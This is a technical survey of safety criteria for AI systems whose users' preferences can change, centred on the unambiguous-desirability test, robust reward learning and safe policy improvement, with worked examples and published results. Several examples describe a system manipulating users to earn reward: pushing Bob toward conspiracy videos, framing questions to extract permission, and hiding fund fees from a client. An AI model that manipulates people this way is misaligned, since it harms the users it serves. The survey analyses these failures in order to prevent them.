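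*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, by Regan and Boutilier, includes a more lifelike test, using a model of a system that prompts a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. Stronger prompts work better but intrude more, and a caregiver would have to say how bad each kind of prompt is. Their method kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies at a time. While waiting for each answer, it dropped policies that previous answers had ruled out and added new ones. The upper limit on regret fell to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for a fixed set of policies, and the method found the optimal policy after about 60. The reduction in questions is impressive, but the answers were simulated from a reward function that never changed.

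### Cautious planning from a posterior

Other methods use evidence about the reward function to calculate a posterior, meaning the probabilities of the possible functions given that evidence. Two of them then plan cautiously.

The first is inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the method treats the function as evidence of what she wants. A candidate for the true reward function becomes more likely if following the written function in those situations would have scored well under the candidate. Suppose she wrote scores for grass and dirt paths, and the robot later comes across lava. Her scores give no useful information about lava, so the posterior includes functions that reward it and functions that penalise it heavily. The robot samples some of these functions and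 chooses the route with the highest worst-case total reward across the sample. If a short cut through lava is worth 11 points more than the safe route under one sampled function and 9 less under another, its average advantage is 1 point. A robot that maximises average reward would therefore take the short cut, while one that compares worst-case gains over the safe route would avoid the lava.

If the robot compares raw totals instead, it has the same problem with zero points as maximin. If it compares each total with the total for inaction under the same sampled function, the rule becomes the smallest-gain rule. The result then satisfies UD for the functions in the sample, but not necessarily for those the sample misses.

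The second method, by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik, dates from 2020 and learns the posterior from demonstrations. It maximises a mixture of expected value and CVaR, which for gains over a baseline is

$$\lambda \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, G_\theta(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi).$$

The baseline can be the demonstrator's behaviour. With $\lambda = 0$ and a small enough $\alpha$, the method reduces to the smallest-gain rule, but even a modest weight on the average can remove that rule's protection. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are equally likely and $\alpha$ is one half, D has an average gain of 4.5 and a CVaR of −1, so the agent chooses D at any $\lambda$ above 2/11.

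### When the agent can change the reward function

Regan and Boutilier's regret method, apprenticeship learning, inverse reward design and Bayesian imitation all assume one fixed reward function that the agent doesn't know. Regan and Boutilier imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function, and they require it to keep the same one at every step because it would otherwise have too much power. Expected value, maximin and CVaR can be calculated without assuming a fixed reward function, but much of the argument for using them depends on that assumption.

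Bob shows what can go wrong. Over ten steps, with equal weight on his two reward functions where a rule needs weights, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Steps of influence | Gain under $R_{\text{natural}}$ | Gain under $R_{\text{influenced}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | −1,100 | 2,000 |
| CVaR of gains, worst 80% | 10 | −1,100 | 2,000 |
| Minimax regret | 6.45 | −710 | 1,290 |
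| Maximin on raw totals | 3.55 | −390 | 710 |
| CVaR of gains, worst 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob had always been one of these two people and the system couldn't tell which, 6.45 steps would be a reasonable hedge, since neither version would score more than 710 points below his best result. But Bob starts out natural and stays that way if the system leaves him alone. The hedge itself turns him into the conspiracy theorist, whose possible losses were a reason for hedging. UD also counts influenced Bob's scores, but only to rule out policies. Missing a gain doesn't violate UD, so the gains influenced Bob would value can't oblige the system to influence him.

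Using realistic probabilities doesn't fix the problem with maximizing expected value. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability that Bob ends up in state $\theta$, the system can control that probability too. Always influencing him then scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores 100, as under the final-reward objective.

Asking questions can also mislead a system. Suppose it asks natural Bob about doing nothing and narrows the reward down to 10. It then shows him a video, asks influenced Bob about conspiracy material, and narrows that reward down to 100. Only one reward function now fits all the answers, so the system recommends showing him videos for ever, with a maximum regret of zero. But neither natural Bob nor influenced Bob has that reward function, and natural Bob would lose 1,100 points over ten steps. If the system had asked both of them about the same action, their answers would have contradicted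 each other and the developers might have noticed. This is another reason to keep the answers from each cognitive state separate.

Collecting all the evidence before the system acts is safer, because the system then can't influence the answers. The designer in the lava example wrote her scores before the robot moved. But if a user's reward function changes later, the system will still follow the one she had at the start.

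A defender of these methods could say that the usual criteria still apply because a person has one true reward function, which takes all her selves into account, and her changing answers are just imperfect evidence of it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but their main argument is that developers couldn't find it. Developers would need either an accurate model of how moods, biases and influence distort people's answers, or a person in a state of mind free of such distortions. The standard model of human choice, in which people pick better options more often but make random mistakes, is clearly wrong, and it is impossible in general to learn both people's biases and their goals from behaviour alone. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that a judge in an ideal state of mind would have to be omniscient. A prior over "true" reward functions would therefore have to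 include somebody's view of which self to trust, and if that view were wrong, no amount of data from Bob could correct it.

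## Guarantees when the model is learned from data

If the model is exact, a policy that passes the UD test does at least as well as inaction, on average, under every reachable reward function. Carroll and colleagues note that in practice, developers would have to learn both the reward functions and how they change. Because a learned model can be wrong, a policy can pass the test and still leave the person worse off than inaction would.

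### Errors in the scores

Suppose every estimated score is within $\delta$ of the true one. Over $H$ steps, a policy's total can be wrong by up to $H\delta$, and the total for inaction can be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. A measured gain can therefore be wrong by up to $2H\delta$. With ten steps and $\delta = 0.1$, developers need a measured gain of at least 2 under every reward function to be sure that no true gain is negative. Inaction needs no margin because its gain is always zero.

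The margin excludes some good policies. One with a true gain of 3.9 may have a measured gain of only 1.9, so it fails. The margin can also exclude the policy that the constrained programme would otherwise choose. In the example with four options, the programme chose a mixture with gains of 6.75 and 0 over option A, with gains of 6 and 1. The agent makes only one decision there, so a $\delta$ of 0.5 requires a margin of 1, which A meets and the mixture doesn't. Developers who use the linear programme can require each gain to be at least the margin instead of zero, and deploy inaction if no policy qualifies.

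A smaller margin is enough if the policy often does nothing. If it does nothing for the first eight steps and acts on the last two, errors in the first eight scores affect both totals equally and cancel, so the margin is $4\delta$, or 0.4.

### Errors in the predicted effects

The transition function also comes from data. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of probability that the estimated function $\hat T$ puts in the wrong place, for any situation and action:

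$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s',\theta'} \big|\hat T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a) - T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\big| \leq \eta.$$

To find the effect on a policy's total, run the policy in the true model and in the estimated one from the same start. After one transition, the two models disagree about at most a share $\eta$ of the probability. Each further transition adds at most another $\eta$, so after $t+1$ transitions they disagree about at most $(t+1)\eta$. If $W$ is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated scores under a reward function, misplacing a share $p$ of the probability changes the expected reward by at most $pW$. The reward at step $t$, counting from zero, depends on at most $t+1$ transitions. The error in the total is therefore at most

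$$\eta W (1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta W H(H+1).$$

A gain compares two totals, so this error doubles. Adding the error from the scores gives a margin of

$$2H\delta + \eta W H(H+1).$$

With ten steps, scores between −1 and 1 and an $\eta$ of 1%, the second term is 2.2, which brings the margin to 4.2. Over twenty steps, the first term doubles to 4, while the second almost quadruples to 8.4. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound for problems with a discount factor $\gamma$. This bound multiplies the error in the rewards by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the error in the transitions by $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the factors are 10 and $90R_{\max}$. The paper also constructs a case in which the error equals the bound.

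Bob's case comes close to the limit too. Giving Bob whatever he wants at the moment passes UD in the original model. But suppose that model misses a 1% chance, at each step where the system does nothing, that he becomes a conspiracy theorist on his own. Once that happens, the system shows him videos until the end. Over ten steps it influences him on 0.44 steps on average, so the true gain under his natural reward function is −48.2, although the measured gain is zero. The bound for this case is 49.5. (Bob's scores depend only on the action, so the reward at step $t$ depends on $t$ transitions, and inaction's total contains no error.)

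A policy that ignores Bob's cognitive state would have received the same total reward under any transition function. Mistakes about how people change do the most damage when the system adapts to the changes, or when the changes affect what people do.

### A reward function missing from the model

No margin can guard against losses under a reward function that the developers left out of the model. If all the records of the bank's assistant come from clients who have never heard of the fund's fees, the developers learn only the uninformed reward function. Buying the fund every month then passes because its gain of 50 exceeds any reasonable margin, even though it loses 200 under the informed reward function.

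A reward function can safely be left out if it is close to a weighted sum of the included ones, with no negative weights. If its scores are within $\delta'$ of that sum at every step, a policy that truly passes under the included functions has a gain of at least $-2H\delta'$ under the missing one. This covers a new opinion that falls between two known ones, but not the informed client, whose score for buying has the opposite sign.

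Developers can't confirm that their list of reachable cognitive states is complete by collecting more data, because no amount of data can prove that a state is unreachable. If a change doesn't occur in 1,000 independent observations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%. Under UD, a state rarer than that can still rule out a policy. Someone therefore has to decide which cognitive states are realistic enough to include, and any guarantee depends on that decision.

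### Staying close to the baseline where data are scarce

Developers who estimate a model from a sample usually can't be certain of $\delta$ or $\eta$, so methods for safe policy improvement allow a small chance of error. These methods use records of a baseline policy in use to search for a new policy that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, performs no worse than the baseline, or worse by at most a small tolerance $\zeta$.

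High-confidence policy improvement does this without a model. It reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely it would be under the new policy (importance sampling). It then calculates a lower confidence limit on the new policy's total reward and accepts the policy only if the limit is high enough. The weights become extreme over long horizons. If the baseline chose between two actions by coin toss for ten steps and the new policy always takes one of them, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy, so the records of 10,000 users would contain about ten useful trajectories.

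*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that estimates a model from recorded data and counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best in the estimated model. For example, suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the records contain too few cases of the third. The new policy still takes the third action 20% of the time and gives the other 80% to whichever of the first two looks better.

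To see why they restrict the policy, consider how much data an unrestricted search would need. According to a result they derive from the work of Petrik and colleagues, the best policy in the estimated model is safe to within $\zeta$ if every action appears in every state at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\alpha}$$

times, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total in absolute value and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. One of their test problems is a grid with 25 squares and four actions, with $\gamma = 0.95$. For a tolerance of a tenth of $V_{\max}$ and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the formula requires about 8.2 million observations of each action in each square.

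SPIBB lets some counts fall below the threshold, and Laroche and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for it. In practice, researchers use much lower thresholds than the formula suggests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 for SPIBB because it seemed to offer the best compromise. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can make a rarely seen action less likely but never more likely. This variant has no safety proof, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and performed better in most cases. So the evidence that these methods are safe at practical sample sizes comes more from experiments than from proofs.

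These methods are also hard to apply to UD. If the baseline is inaction, its records contain no other action, so SPIBB always chooses inaction. Importance sampling fails too, because it can only reweight actions that the baseline sometimes took. Developers could use an existing system as the baseline if it varies its actions and passes UD when compared with inaction, but they would need other evidence that it passes.

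### Several reward functions at once

SPIBB protects one total, while UD has to protect one for each cognitive state. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the method to $d$ reward functions. They require

$$\mathbb{P}\big(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \ \text{ for all } k \mid \text{data}\big) > 1 - \alpha,$$

where $J_k$ is the expected total under reward function $k$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. Apart from the tolerance and the chance of error, this is the UD condition with an existing system as the reference. Among the policies that meet it, they look for the one with the highest weighted sum of totals, using weights that the user chooses.

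Their version of SPIBB solves a small linear programme in each state. It limits how far the new policy may depart from the baseline, and changes to an action's probability count more towards that limit when the model's estimates for the action are less certain. In every state, the new choice of action must also look no worse than the baseline's under each reward function. UD requires this only of the total reward from the start. With "stop coaching" as the baseline, the per-state condition would rule out the second year of the runner's training programme.

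Satija and colleagues also adapt high-confidence improvement. They calculate a separate lower limit for each reward function and divide the permitted chance of error equally among the limits. With 20 reward functions and 5% overall, each limit may fail with a probability of 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of error within 5% because the chance that at least one limit fails is never larger than the sum of the separate chances. If errors are roughly normal, each limit must then be 2.81 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.64. Offsetting the wider margin takes about three times as much data as a single reward function would need, or about four and a half times as much with 200 reward functions. For their version of SPIBB, Satija and colleagues show that the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $d$, an increase they call almost imperceptible.

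However, the data requirement stays this low only if the records contain every reward at every step. In their problems, one observation yields all $d$ rewards, but when Diana is tired, she can report only what she thinks while tired. If 20 cognitive states each supply a twentieth of the answers, developers need about 20 times as many answers to estimate each reward function as precisely, even before they account for dividing the 5%.

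Satija and colleagues tested SPIBB and high-confidence improvement on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. The agent earned one reward for reaching a goal quickly and another for staying out of pits. The baseline mixed an optimal policy with random moves, and the data consisted of 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. A new policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either reward, and the permitted failure rate was 10%. Maximising only the weighted sum of the rewards failed often at every amount of data. Adding constraints calculated from the estimated model, with no allowance for error, helped when data were plentiful but still failed often when they were scarce. SPIBB and high-confidence improvement both stayed below 10% at every amount of data, although SPIBB failed more often when the researchers loosened its limit on departures from the baseline. With tuned settings, SPIBB improved on the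 baseline more than high-confidence improvement did for the same amount of data.

The failures with scarce data matter for ParetoUD because the linear programme would have the same weakness if developers treated estimates as exact.

The second experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Satija and colleagues grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and their treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other subtracted 10 points for every treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. These are the estimated results for two choices of weights, with the rare-treatment penalty written as a positive number, so that lower is better:

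| Method | Survival (weight on survival only) | Rare treatments (weight on survival only) | Survival (equal weights) | Rare treatments (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum alone | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Constraints without an allowance for error | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
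| High-confidence improvement | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

With all the weight on survival, the cautious methods barely departed from what the doctors did. The weighted sum alone scored far higher, at 97.68 out of a possible 100, but this is more likely an error in the estimate than a real improvement, because it would mean that almost every patient survived. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. A policy trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of those states, and SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93.

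All these scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating the policies as ready for a hospital. The experiment is also easier than the problem with Alice or Bob in one respect, because researchers can get survival and the rarity of a treatment from the records, but not a person's reward function in another cognitive state.

### People who change for other reasons

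The guarantees so far assume that people will keep reacting as they did when the developers collected the data. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, Tomashevskiy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change: passive change, which has outside causes; active change, which the learning agent causes; and mixtures of the two. Tomashevskiy finds that few studies address safety under such change, and that most work on adapting to it focuses on performance.

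Chandak and colleagues deal with passive change. Their method, SPIN, compares a candidate policy with a policy known to be safe and aims to ensure, with probability $1-\alpha$, that the candidate will do at least as well in a future episode. It works as follows:

1. Split the records in two. Use one part to find a candidate and the other to test it, so that a policy can't pass merely by fitting the noise in the data that selected it.
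2. Use importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode.
3. Fit a smooth curve to each policy's estimates and extend it to the future episode.
4. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random to generate many alternative histories, and use the spread of the resulting forecasts to calculate confidence limits.
5. Adopt the candidate only if its lower limit is above the safe policy's upper limit.

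The last step is stricter than it needs to be because it compares one policy's worst case with the other's best. Petrik and colleagues object to such comparisons, and their objection applies here because a bad season may lower both forecasts together.

Chandak and colleagues tried SPIN on a simulated recommender whose user's interests followed a seasonal cycle, and on a simulator of diabetes treatment. They allowed a 5% chance of adopting a worse policy. These are the percentages of violations for the recommender:

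| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Ignoring change was most dangerous when the change was slow. Fast change made the data so noisy that the ordinary test rarely approved a new policy, but under slow change the test assigned high confidence to estimates that were already out of date. SPIN slightly exceeded 5% at the higher speeds. Its proof applies only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and only if performance follows a smooth curve of the assumed kind, which a sudden conversion or bereavement would disrupt.

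*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one total reward while keeping another above a threshold. The rewards and transitions may change suddenly between episodes, as long as the total size of the changes stays within a limit that the developers know. The algorithm discards its old estimates at regular intervals and starts again, so that outdated records don't distort its estimates for long.

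Their guarantee is weaker than UD because it covers only the sum of the shortfalls over all episodes. A policy with a gain of 5 a day for a hundred days and −5 a day for the next hundred would count as having no violation. In one of their settings, the bound on the total violation grows with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes. If the budget stays the same, eight times as many episodes make this bound four times as large, so the bound on the average violation per episode halves.

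That result also requires some policy to satisfy the constraint by some margin in every episode. For UD, such a policy would have to do strictly better than inaction under every reward function, which is impossible in Bob's case. Ding and Lavaei offer an alternative condition, which requires the developers to know how much the constraint and the transitions will change between each restart and the next.

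### Why these methods exclude change that the agent causes

Chandak and colleagues assume that past actions don't affect how the problem changes, and they state this as a limitation. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) makes the same assumption. Ding and Lavaei give each episode its own rewards and transitions, which don't depend on the agent's earlier policies.

The forecasts need this assumption because they estimate how a candidate would have done with the people in the records. Those people lived with the old policy, and the candidate might have changed them. Suppose the site that can show news or clickbait tried clickbait on a few first-time visitors each month and recorded only that visit. Trusting visitors give clickbait 8 and news 5, so the forecast for clickbait stays at 8 every month. If the site then shows clickbait to everyone on every visit, each user gives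 it 8 once and 0 from then on. The forecast would be wrong even with unlimited records of first visits.

A budget for total change has a similar problem if the agent can change people. The amount of change then depends on the policy, so the developers can't know the budget until they know which policy the agent will choose.

A DR-MDP avoids this problem because its transition function already includes people's reactions to the system. But it treats a person's whole time with the system as one episode, so the developers need records of many people over the full period. The longer horizon also increases the margins. Outside events can still change the transition function, for instance if people become more suspicious of chatbots over the years. A complete guarantee would have to cover both kinds of change, and none of these methods does.

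### Learning from many people

Carroll and colleagues outline how developers could learn such a model. Developers would group people who are in the same cognitive state and apply a reward-learning method to each group, which gives one reward function per state. They would then estimate the transition function from records of how people move between states. This assumes that developers can observe each person's cognitive state (it was inferred in the 2022 recommender simulations), that different people can share a state and respond alike when they do, and that the data cover all the relevant states and transitions.

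If people in a group have different reward functions, the group's estimate can hide a loss. Suppose a policy produces a gain of 4 for half of the group and a loss of 2 for the other half. Under the group's estimated reward function, the policy has a gain of 1, so it passes even though half the people lose. Smaller groups reduce this risk but leave less data for estimating each reward function.

Learning 20 reward functions, each with 100 scores between −1 and 1, takes about 4.5 million answers if every score must be within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence overall. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, which requires about 2,260 answers per score. Testing a single policy takes only about 24,000 comparisons to measure all 20 gains with a margin of 2, if people in each cognitive state compare sampled ten-step histories under the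 policy and under inaction. Both figures assume independent answers that are correct on average.

Coverage is probably the hardest condition to meet. Data from existing people covers the cognitive states that existing influences produce, but a new kind of companion or adviser might produce others. Developers can look for people who reached a state without using the system, such as existing conspiracy theorists, which is better than creating new ones. To learn influenced Bob's reward function from Bob himself, the system would have to influence him at least once, so the experiment would fail the test it was collecting data for.

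### Questions can change the answers

Even asking people directly can influence them. In a DR-MDP, a question is an action, and $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ may give it an effect on the person's cognitive state. If an assistant asks Alice every week how worried she is about her health, the questions may keep her worried, which counts as influence whatever she answers. Her answers are also less useful, because they describe how worried she is when asked every week, which may differ from how worried she would otherwise be.

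Developers therefore need to treat the questions they ask users as part of the policy they test, and compare that policy with taking no action and asking no questions. They could question only a random sample of users and later check whether those users differ from the rest. This would reveal an average effect, though detecting it requires a final survey, which also involves asking questions. Asking fewer questions also helps, so it is important to choose them carefully.

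Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a household robot that knows it may change some features of the home and must leave others alone, but doesn't know whether it may change the rest. It treats every unknown feature as forbidden until the user gives permission. In their example, the robot has to switch something off quickly. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, while others involve moving boxes or opening a door.

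The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It finds the best plan assuming it may change any feature it is unsure about, and this plan crosses the carpet. It then rules out crossing the carpet and finds the best remaining plan, which moves a box and opens a door. It repeats this with other combinations of forbidden features until no new features appear in the plans. The robot never asks about another box and another door, because none of these plans would touch them.

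If the robot may ask about only $k$ features, it applies minimax regret to the possible sets of $k$ questions instead of to policies. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and took less time. Its advantage over a quicker rule of thumb was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

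Developers could apply the same idea to UD by asking only about scores that could change which policy they deploy. In Taylor's case, the result of the test depends on whether the teacher gives cooking 1 or −1, but not on whether the undecided Taylor gives it 10 or 12.

However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has already sorted the features into permitted and forbidden ones, and that asking doesn't change how they are sorted. If the wording of a question can turn a refusal into permission, a robot that values permission has a reason to choose the persuasive wording. The user may also give permission in only one of their cognitive states, as when Alice allows the burger she earlier asked her assistant to refuse. Under UD, that isn't enough to justify ordering the burger.

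## When only inaction passes the test

Under UD, every version of Alice has a veto, so one cognitive state in which she objects to the burger is enough to rule it out. The same veto applies to help that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism the main downside of their criterion. They worked out the ParetoUD policy for five small examples, and in four of them (Bob's conspiracy theories, the poet, the clickbait site and Diana's personal trainer) that policy is inaction. In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system makes him worry about dehydration until he aims for three. Carroll and colleagues mark that policy as hard to assess.

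A longer list of reward functions makes a veto more likely. Suppose each reward function has an independent 95% chance of rating an action at least as highly as inaction. With 20 reward functions, the action passes 36% of the time, and with 100 it passes 0.6%. The versions of one person usually agree more than this, but a single version that rates the action below inaction is enough to veto it.

### When nothing beats inaction

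In a finite model, one can say exactly when this happens. Every policy has a list of gains, one for each reward function. Mixing two policies averages their lists, so the achievable lists form a convex set. Inaction is the point in this set where every gain is zero. No policy has a positive gain under every reward function exactly when there are weights $w_\theta \geq 0$, adding up to one, such that

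$$\sum_\theta w_\theta \big[EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big] \leq 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

In other words, inaction must be optimal for some weighted average of the reward functions.

If such weights exist, no policy can have all its gains above zero, because its weighted sum would be positive. Conversely, suppose no policy has all its gains above zero. The achievable lists and the all-positive lists are then convex sets that don't overlap, so a flat surface separates them. This surface passes through the point for inaction, where every gain is zero, because all-positive lists can be arbitrarily close to that point. The weights give the direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing toward the all-positive lists. No weight can be negative, because raising the corresponding gain in an all-positive list far enough would then move the list across the surface.

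A policy can pass UD without any positive gains, so "only inaction passes" is a slightly stronger claim, and it requires weights that are all above zero. With such weights, any policy that passes has a gain of exactly zero under every reward function. In a finite model, the converse is also true. If one of the weights had to be zero, a policy with gains of 0 and 5 might still pass.

For Bob, let $w$ be the weight on his natural reward function. Influencing him on $n$ steps has gains of $-110n$ and $200n$, so inaction is optimal when

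$$-110w + 200(1-w) \leq 0, \quad \text{that is, when } w \geq \tfrac{20}{31}.$$

Any weight from 20/31 (about 65%) up to just below 1 therefore proves that the system can't influence Bob at all and still pass.

Bob's natural reward function rules out all influence by itself, because inaction is its best policy. But a deadlock can also arise when no reward function ranks inaction first. Suppose option A's gains over inaction are 3 under one reward function and −4 under another, while option B's are −4 and 3. Each reward function ranks one option above inaction, but with equal weights both options average −0.5, so no mixture of them passes.

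Developers can use the linear programme for ParetoUD to find weights for which inaction is optimal. If its best weighted gain is zero, only policies that tie with inaction pass. Adding each constraint's dual value to the weight of its reward function then gives the weights. With starting weights of 1 and 1 in Bob's case, the smallest dual value that works is 9/11 on the natural reward function, which gives weights in the ratio 20 to 11. Anyone can check the result by solving one ordinary MDP with those weights.

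### Whose reward functions count

The result also depends on which reward functions are on the list. Carroll and colleagues include every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, even a policy that nobody would deploy. Suppose again that Taylor the teacher scores cooking at −1, so that encouraging cooking fails. If the developers remove the system's ability to encourage teaching, Taylor can no longer become a teacher, so that reward function drops off the list and encouraging cooking passes with gains of 10 and 10. A system that could persuade people of almost anything would make almost any opinion reachable, including opposition to almost any action. It is therefore harder for more persuasive systems to pass, even if they never use the ability.

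Excluding states that won't occur under the chosen policy, on the grounds that nobody will be in them to complain, would let the developers choose the judges along with the policy. The bank's assistant that buys the expensive fund every month would pass with a gain of 50, because its client never learns about the fees. Adding the states that occur under inaction wouldn't help, because an idle assistant doesn't explain the fees either. A better compromise might be to include the states that any reasonable policy would produce. Explaining fees is reasonable, so the informed client would count, but somebody would have to decide what else is reasonable.

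The case for excluding states produced by manipulation is stronger. A chatbot could, for example, be able to turn a patient against all medical treatment by lying to her about doctors. After hearing those lies, she would score treatment below inaction, so any policy that simply arranges treatment would fail the test, even though the chatbot hasn't lied to her. Pettigrew discusses the worry that manipulation makes a person's approval of a nudge worthless. If it does, it presumably makes her refusal worthless too.

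But a cognitive state describes only how the patient evaluates treatment, not how she came to evaluate it that way. She might reach the same distrust after a doctor mistreated her, and then her refusal would deserve respect. A modeller could include the cause in the state, which would make the model larger. Someone would still have to decide which causes count as manipulation, though, and Carroll and colleagues designed UD to avoid that decision. The exclusion changes nothing in Bob's case, because natural Bob's scores rule out the videos.

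Ideal states raise the opposite question of whether to include states that Carroll and colleagues leave out. They quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of ideal observers, who are fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal. The argument for leaving ideal observers out is that nobody can ask them anything, so developers would have to supply their scores and could easily attribute their own opinions to them.

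Leaving them out causes a problem when the system can't provide a fact that matters. If the bank's assistant had no way to explain the fees, the informed client would be unreachable and buying the fund would pass. Including an ideally informed client would prevent this, but it wouldn't make UD less conservative, because she would add a veto without removing any others. Carroll and colleagues note that an additional reward function also weakens the efficiency requirement, since a policy must do at least as well under one more function to dominate another policy. Someone who wants the ideal self to overrule the others is proposing the privileged-reward objective.

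### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

The example of Diana's personal trainer shows most clearly how much benefit the veto can block. Its numbers are the same as in Bob's example, so nudging her at each of ten steps has gains of −1,100 (tired) and 2,000 (energised). UD therefore allows no nudges.

If it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any rule based only on the mathematical structure gets one of them wrong. That includes UD and the seven objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare it with. They also imagine a single problem that begins at random with either Bob or Diana, and claim that any utility function for whole trajectories would lead to the wrong behaviour for one of them. Strictly speaking, that claim is too strong, because a utility function could refer to Bob and Diana by name and treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that developers can write such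 objectives for simple examples, but doubt that anybody could do it for something as varied as a social media feed.

Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right. They note that it may be paternalistic, since she may have good reasons for wanting peace, and they rate inaction as roughly acceptable and nudging as hard to assess. So UD's answer isn't clearly a mistake. But UD leaves Diana on the couch for the same reason that it protects Bob, and it would do so even if her doctor, her family and Diana herself a day later all thought she should have gone for a run.

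The veto can also prevent an AI from correcting a false belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which brief AI-generated dialogues reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. If a believer would rather not have had such a conversation, and her reward function reflects that, starting one fails UD even if her belief is false.

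### Weaker versions of the test

Developers could make UD less conservative in several ways. This table applies five of them to Bob and Diana over ten steps. "Influence" means a conspiracy video for Bob and a nudge for Diana.

| Version | A policy passes if | Influence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated loss of 55 | No gain is below −55 | Half a step on average, for both |
| Required share of one half | At least half the gains are zero or more | Any amount, for both |
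| Equal weights | The average gain is zero or more | Any amount, for both |
| Restricted set | No gain is negative under the remaining reward functions | Depends on which ones remain |
| Scores for being changed | No gain is negative once these scores are included | Can differ between Bob and Diana |

The first three use only the original numbers, so they can't treat Bob and Diana differently unless the developers set the tolerance, share or weights separately for each case.

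**Tolerated loss.** A tolerance removes vetoes based on trivial losses. With a tolerance of 1, an option that gains 10 under one reward function and loses 1 under another passes. The developers have to judge how much loss is trivial, which requires a meaningful scale. If natural Bob had reported every score on a scale ten times as large, a tolerance of 55 would allow only a twentieth of a step. The developers could instead set the tolerance at 5% of the difference between the best and worst totals under each reward function, which gives natural Bob the same 55, but the limit would then depend on how bad the worst option is. Small losses also accumulate, so ten assistants that each use their full tolerance could cause a person ten times as much loss as one.

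**Required share.** Requiring a policy to pass under, say, 90% of the reward functions stops a single unusual cognitive state from blocking everything. But this rule ignores how much the policy loses under the remaining reward functions, which may include the person's current one. The developers also have to decide how finely to divide cognitive states, because splitting one into several makes it count more. A mixture of passing policies can also fail. If a policy must pass under two of three reward functions, policies with gains of (1, 1, −5) and (−5, 1, 1) both pass, but a fair coin toss between them has expected gains of (−2, 1, −2) and fails. The passing policies therefore no longer form a convex set, so the linear programme no longer works.

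**Probability weights.** As with expected value, the developers have to compare points between selves and say what the weights mean. If the weights are the probabilities of each state under inaction, natural Bob and tired Diana get all the weight, and the system leaves both of them alone. Equal weights allow it to influence both. To protect Bob and nudge Diana, the developers have to give natural Bob a weight of at least 20/31 and tired Diana a weight of less than 20/31, so they must already have judged which kind of influence is welcome when they choose the weights.

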